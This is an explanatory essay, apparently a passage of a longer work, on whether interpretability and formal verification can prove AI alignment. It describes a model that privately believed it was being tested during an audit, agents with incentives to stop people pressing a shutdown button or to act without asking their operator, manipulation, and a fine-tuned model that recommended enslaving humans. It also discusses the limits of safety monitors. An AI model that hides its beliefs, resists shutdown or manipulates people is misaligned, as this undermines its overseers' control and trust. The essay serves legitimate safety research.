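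*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of the new tools, which converts a model's internal activity into sentences. The method trains two copies of the model under study, one to describe a set of activity values in words and the other to reconstruct the values from that description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have carried much of the information. Anthropic used the tool when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

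Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true or readable descriptions. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code, or the first could add plausible details that the second does not use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings by other methods, and found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence. Unlike a proof, a monitor checks one run at a time, so it might catch a deceptive answer without guaranteeing anything about the next one. In Sha's designs, the monitor that decides when to switch controllers is much smaller than the system it monitors, but the translator here starts out as a copy of the model, so anyone who relies on it must also trust a second large network.

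### Would hand-written systems be clearer?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that systems people write by hand in logic or ordinary code are no more interpretable than neural networks. Much of their apparent clarity comes from labels. If a programmer names a node in a causal diagram "rain", readers assume that it represents rain, but the calculation would be the same if the name were "node 17". When a system learns its nodes from data, nobody supplies the names, and a name that someone adds later may be wrong.

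A year later, 1a3orn made the stronger claim that giant matrices may be about the clearest form general intelligence can take. Nobody can test this directly without a hand-written system of comparable ability, and decades of work on Cyc and similar projects have not produced one.

Mayer disagreed with Byrnes, arguing that a network's method can itself be hard to follow, however it is written. For example, researchers have found a small network that learned to do modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of a clock face) using Fourier transforms, which involve adding up waves. Even if someone rewrote that method neatly in Python, it would be harder to follow than the one-line version a programmer would write. ARC's hand-built network for finding the second-largest number is further evidence for this, since it was far easier to explain than the network trained for the same task.

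Byrnes did not think such examples carry over. The Python version of modular arithmetic has no unlabeled numbers, but he expected that any AGI able to do something useful in the real world would need a great many. This is why he compared an image classifier's weights to five million lines of Python full of nonsense names. Mayer replied that code has a discrete structure, which makes it easier to prove things about and lets people rewrite it step by step into a clearer form without changing what it does. He also guessed that a readable image classifier might need only hundreds of lines. Byrnes answered that people can recognise at least tens of thousands of kinds of object, far too many to fit in hundreds of lines, and that rewriting would only make a very obscure program somewhat less obscure.

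Recent work has strengthened both positions. If Cammarata's estimate is roughly right, researchers can now attach a reasonably accurate description to most neurons. This is like replacing most of the nonsense names in Byrnes's Python with sensible ones, and it would remove much of the advantage that Wentworth said labels give hand-written code. Mayer still has a point about proofs, because a Python program can keep variables private to one function, whereas a neuron's output goes into a list that every later layer can read.

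Even a clean program might not keep the most dangerous knowledge in one place. Mayer had hoped to stop an AGI from thinking about human psychology, which would make it harder for the AGI to manipulate people. Byrnes objected that an algorithm able to learn about cars by watching a street would also learn about the people there. Programmers could write a separate module for knowledge about humans, but the rest of the system would still learn from data full of people and build up its own knowledge of them.

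## What a proof of alignment would have to state

Even if researchers could read every neuron in an AGI and prove any true statement about what it does, they would still have to choose which statement to prove. Keles has noticed a shift toward this problem in ordinary software, where people used to ask how to prove something and now ask what they can prove.

A simple design doesn't settle what a proof of alignment would have to state, because a specification describes what people need from a system, not how the system works. For example, a program that approves every loan application could be one line long. Proving that it complies with lending law would still require a precise version of the law, just as long as the one needed for a bank's million-line program.

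### Three requirements

Memory safety means that a program never reads or writes memory it has no right to use. If M(t) is the set of addresses the program may use at time t, the requirement is that

for every run and every time t, any address the program accesses at t is in M(t).

This statement is the same for a program of 200 lines and one of 20 million, so Anthropic could use a single form of specification, which includes memory safety, for 123 libraries.

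Proving functional correctness requires a new specification for each system, because somebody has to write down what every function should do. seL4 has 4,900 lines of specification for 8,700 lines of C. A simpler design can shorten this kind of specification only if the system does less. Most commercial software has no such specification, as Mike Dodds complained in *Specifications Don't Exist* (Galois, 2025).

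The requirement people care about most is that an AGI acts as its principals, the people it works for, would want. Researchers have no accepted formal statement of this requirement. It covers what people would want in situations they have never considered, and the principals may disagree with one another.

| Requirement | Formal statement | Length | Shorter for a simpler design? |
|---|---|---|---|
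| Memory safety | Standard | One line, plus a model of the machine | No |
| Functional correctness | Different for each system | 4,900 lines for seL4 | Yes, if the design does less |
| Acts as its principals would want | None that researchers accept | Unknown | Probably not |

### Why human values may need a long description

Yudkowsky has argued since the 2000s that no short statement captures what people want. In a 2007 essay, he imagined a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so he asks for the distance between her and the building to increase. A firefighter might carry her 50 metres away, but a gas main explosion that threw her body 200 metres would satisfy the request better. The user could add that she must be alive, but she might then survive with terrible injuries, and each correction leaves out something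 else he cares about.

Two years later he argued that leaving out a single value could ruin the result. If an AGI had every human value except the dislike of boredom, it might fill the future with repetitions of one excellent experience. In this view, human values have a large description length.

In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that language models had weakened the case for worrying about how to specify human values, since GPT-4 could already judge ordinary moral situations about as sensibly as most people. Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted that an advanced AI would understand human values, only that anyone could make it pursue them. Barnett's point helps less with a proof than it seems to, because a model's understanding of values is in its weights. If developers used that model as the specification, they would be proving that one opaque network satisfies a specification contained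 in another.

Robin Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that specifying correct behaviour has theoretical limits as well as practical ones. He shows that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. This is a worst-case result, like the one for ReLU networks, and verifiers still settle most questions about those networks. The lack of an agreed statement to verify is a more immediate obstacle.

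### Narrower properties

Developers might not need a full statement of human values. They could try to prove something narrower, for example that an AGI stays within its task or lets people shut it down.

Staying within a task is easy to specify when the limit is a list of permitted actions or a maximum payment. It is much harder when the limit concerns side effects. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed one measure in 2019, which penalises an action a in situation s by

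the average over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|,

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could afterwards achieve some other goal i. Disabling its own off switch would make an agent better able to achieve almost any goal, so the penalty would be high. But spreading a damaging rumour might leave the agent's abilities unchanged, and the penalty would then be zero. The formula is precise, but it measures the agent's power and not the harm to other people.

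Shutdown has received more attention. In 2015, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues analyzed an agent with a shutdown button. If the agent expects 100 points for continuing its work and 0 for shutting down, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. The designers can remove that reason by giving it 100 points for shutting down too. However, the agent is then indifferent to whether the button works, so it will leave a broken button unrepaired if fixing it would lose it one point. Soares and colleagues found that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

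In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried making the agent unsure of what people want. Let U be the value of the agent's plan to its operator. The agent can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or let the operator decide. If the operator permits the plan exactly when U is positive, then

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

where E is the agent's expected value. The agent therefore never expects to lose by asking.

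The result depends on the operator's judgement. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 7 on average, and asking a perfect operator is worth 9. If the operator makes the wrong decision with probability q, asking is worth 9 − 11q. An agent that thought its operator was wrong more than about 18% of the time would act without asking.

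Aran Nayebi went further in 2025 with an agent that has five separate objectives in strict order of priority. Deferring to people and keeping the off switch available come before doing the task. He proved that such an agent accepts shutdown over many steps, and that the chance of a violation stays bounded if the agent learns the objectives with small errors. He also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every tampered-with agent, whether it will ever violate the objectives.

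Researchers can now state the shutdown requirement fairly precisely, and have proved that some idealised agents meet it. But these theorems assume that the agent maximises particular functions, and nobody knows how to prove this about a large trained network. A compact design that stored its objectives explicitly could have an advantage here, if its learned parts did not undermine those objectives. Even then, an AGI that accepts shutdown could do a great deal of harm before anyone realised it should be shut down.

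Some researchers start with trained models and look for properties they can certify. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a PLDI keynote abstract, gives secure code generation and catastrophic risks in conversation as examples. According to the abstract, the resulting guarantees generalise better than those from benchmarks or red teaming. These properties are closer than memory safety to what an AGI's principals would want, but someone still has to define a catastrophic conversation.

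### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

Specifications can be wrong even when experts write them for a well-understood purpose. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which keeps copies of data on several servers so that a service can survive failures. In more than eight months of searching, the researchers found no mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. Such mistakes are common in unverified systems, even mature ones.

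They did find 16 bugs elsewhere. Eleven were in the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications. The buggy parts typically had only a few hundred lines of code, a tiny fraction of the trusted base.

One specification bug concerned repeated requests. Suppose a client asks IronFleet to add 1 to a counter, and the network delivers the message twice. The counter should go up by only 1, and IronFleet had code to recognise the duplicate, but its specification did not require this. The researchers disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification.

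IronFleet's developers confirmed that the specification left this out, but said they had known about it. They had proved linearizability, and their definition of it did not cover repeated requests. Fonseca and colleagues thought most users would expect it to. The experts disagreed about what a proof of linearizability guaranteed even though it is a standard technical term with a long literature, and "aligned" has no comparable standard meaning or literature.

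The other specification bug was a simple slip. Chapar had an example program in which one user uploads a photo and then posts "Uploaded". Anyone who can see the post should also be able to see the photo. The program was supposed to check that the photo wasn't empty, but it checked the post instead, just after confirming that the post said "Uploaded", so the check could never fail.

Mistaken assumptions about the outside world caused most of the problems in the shim layer. Verdi erased the old copy of its data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost everything in the old copy. Chapar relied on its network never losing or repeating a message, although its type of connection can do both. Nine of the eleven shim bugs could make a server crash or hang. Two of the bugs in the verification tools were arguably worse, because they could make a tool accept an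 incorrect program.

Fonseca and colleagues warn against generalising too far from three systems and 16 bugs. Still, the pattern is encouraging for proof itself, since none of the bugs were in the verified protocols. The bugs came from what the developers had assumed or left out.

The researchers suggest looking for gaps in the specification by deliberately damaging the code. If the damaged version still passes verification, the specification may require too little. DeepMind later did something similar with Signal. A proposed specification of alignment could be tested the same way. It would be too weak if a proof method certified the version of GPT-4o that recommended enslaving humans after training on insecure code.

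### Proving things about the specification

The short theorems that the seL4 group proved about its long specification also help to guard against mistakes in it. In simplified form, the integrity theorem says that

if program p runs and object o changes, then the access policy lets p change o.

This sentence takes far less time to read than the 4,900-line specification. It depends on definitions of "object", "change" and "policy", and Matichuk counted 1,083 definitions behind the full theorem. But people can judge whether the sentence expresses what they want, which is difficult with the whole specification.

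A short property can also expose a weakness in the long specification. seL4's confidentiality theorem states that a program cannot obtain information the policy forbids it to have. The original specification had a loose rule for the scheduler, so a kernel could choose which threads to run based on a secret, and another program could then infer the secret from the order in which the threads ran. The group had to tighten the specification before it could prove confidentiality.

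An AGI could also have an integrity theorem, for example that the system changes only the files, accounts and machines it has permission to change. Ordinary code could enforce this. But an AGI with permission to send messages could use them to manipulate people without changing any forbidden files. To rule that out, people would need a short property about manipulation that they could trust as much as the one about access.

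### Guaranteed safe AI

A requirement about manipulation, injury or poverty concerns the world outside the computer, so a proof needs some description of that world. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out how this might work in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They describe a family of approaches with three components. A world model predicts how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the model. For example, the guarantee might be that

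P(the system violates S, according to W) ≤ δ,

where W is the world model, S the specification and δ a small number.

The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but it can leave out the rest. Where possible, its errors should overstate the danger. The braking car needs 25 metres to stop on a dry road. A cautious model could allow for ice by assuming an eighth of the braking force, which raises the distance to 200 metres. A proof using this model would cover both dry and icy roads, but the car would have to keep so far from everything ahead that it might be useless in a city.

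The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the model. If the model has a probability m of being wrong in a way that matters, the real chance of a violation can be as high as δ + m. If δ is one in a billion and m is 1%, the risk could be as high as about 1%, and further work on the proof would hardly change that. The framework allows for several world models with different probabilities, which helps with known uncertainties but not with possibilities that nobody included.

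An AGI might learn its world model from data. In the review *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) concludes that such a model's predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety, because errors can enter at any stage from observation to action and can persist when the system updates its model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents also build a simpler symbolic model that a verifier can work with. The proposal draws on research showing that it is possible to measure how far such a simplified model departs from the original.

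Small errors in a model's predictions can add up. If its probabilities are off by at most ε at each step, its prediction about T steps can be off by as much as Tε. With ε at one in 10,000, the possible error is 1% after 100 steps and 100% after 10,000, at which point the bound guarantees nothing. Real errors may partly cancel, but a proof would have to show that they do.

### Can anyone model enough of the world?

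Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can build world models good enough for the most serious risks. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he points out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. A prover would also need accurate data about the starting conditions. He is puzzled that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed these limits, which engineers have understood for decades.

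If a small error in measuring the starting data doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend an accurate forecast by only about ten days.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, makes a similar objection about biology in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says some proposals would in effect require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. They would need quantum chemistry, and biologists don't yet know what much of the RNA they find is doing. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. He also thinks developers who restricted themselves to verified tools instead of building generally capable AI couldn't compete.

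Steve Omohundro, who wrote an earlier proposal for provably safe systems with the physicist Max Tegmark, replies that simulating a system step by step is only one way to prove things about it. He gives the example of a weight on a spring, which obeys

m d²x/dt² = −kx,

where m is the mass, x the distance from the resting point and k the stiffness of the spring. It follows from this equation that the energy E = ½mv² + ½kx², where v is the speed, never changes. Since ½kx² can't exceed E, the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. If E is at most 1 joule and k is 200 newtons per metre, the limit is 10 centimetres. Nobody needs to know where the weight started or to simulate its motion.

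This is a good answer to the claim that proofs always need exact starting data. Conservation of energy is an invariant, like those in the seL4 proof, and one upper limit replaces the detailed measurements. But the proof fails if someone pushes the weight, because that adds energy. An AGI acts among people who respond to it, and nobody has found a comparable invariant that limits what a manipulated person might do.

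Omohundro also argues, in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that general results like the halting problem don't matter much because people can design systems to be verifiable. This is a fair reply for software and hardware, and Cogent is an example of such a design. It does less to answer Dickson's main concern, the world around the system, because engineers can't redesign an immune system or an electorate to make proofs easier, as they can a file system. Another commenter, a keen supporter of programs that carry their own proofs, still called the proposals Dickson criticises wildly unrealistic.

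In the same exchange, Omohundro expected AI to match human PhDs at proving theorems by 2026, and thought this would lead to many safety applications. He was right about the theorems, but even a stronger prover would need someone to provide the world model and the safety specification for an AGI. The Riemann hypothesis didn't pose this problem, because mathematicians had agreed on its statement for more than a century.

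### From aligned behaviour to secure machines

Much current work in formal methods has more modest aims than proving an AGI aligned. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* says that applying formal methods directly to the learned part of a system is a nonstarter, citing the resources needed for proofs about toy transformers. It adds that a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. The post favours securing the infrastructure around AI, and describes verified components as one imperfect layer of protection among several.

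Omohundro sees hardware as a good place to start. If people could prove that the chips AI runs on resist tampering, they could enforce limits on how much computing power an AI system uses and whether it can copy itself. Such limits require modelling the chip and possible attacks on it, a much smaller task than modelling society. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure AI infrastructure.

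The newsletter that covered guaranteed safe AI has moved in the same direction, announcing a more explicit focus on AI security in late 2025 under the title *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025). Safeguarded AI, a British government research programme that Dalrymple started, now emphasises that AI agents write software faster than people can verify it. Ammann (2026), in the second version of the programme's thesis, expects the same problem in science, engineering and decision-making, and wants AI to help with mathematical modelling as well as proof.

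Better modelling could eventually make some requirements about the physical world easier to verify. Security work can succeed sooner because its requirements are easier to state. A verified access-control system could stop a thief from copying an AGI's weights, and it would work equally well whether or not the AGI was aligned.
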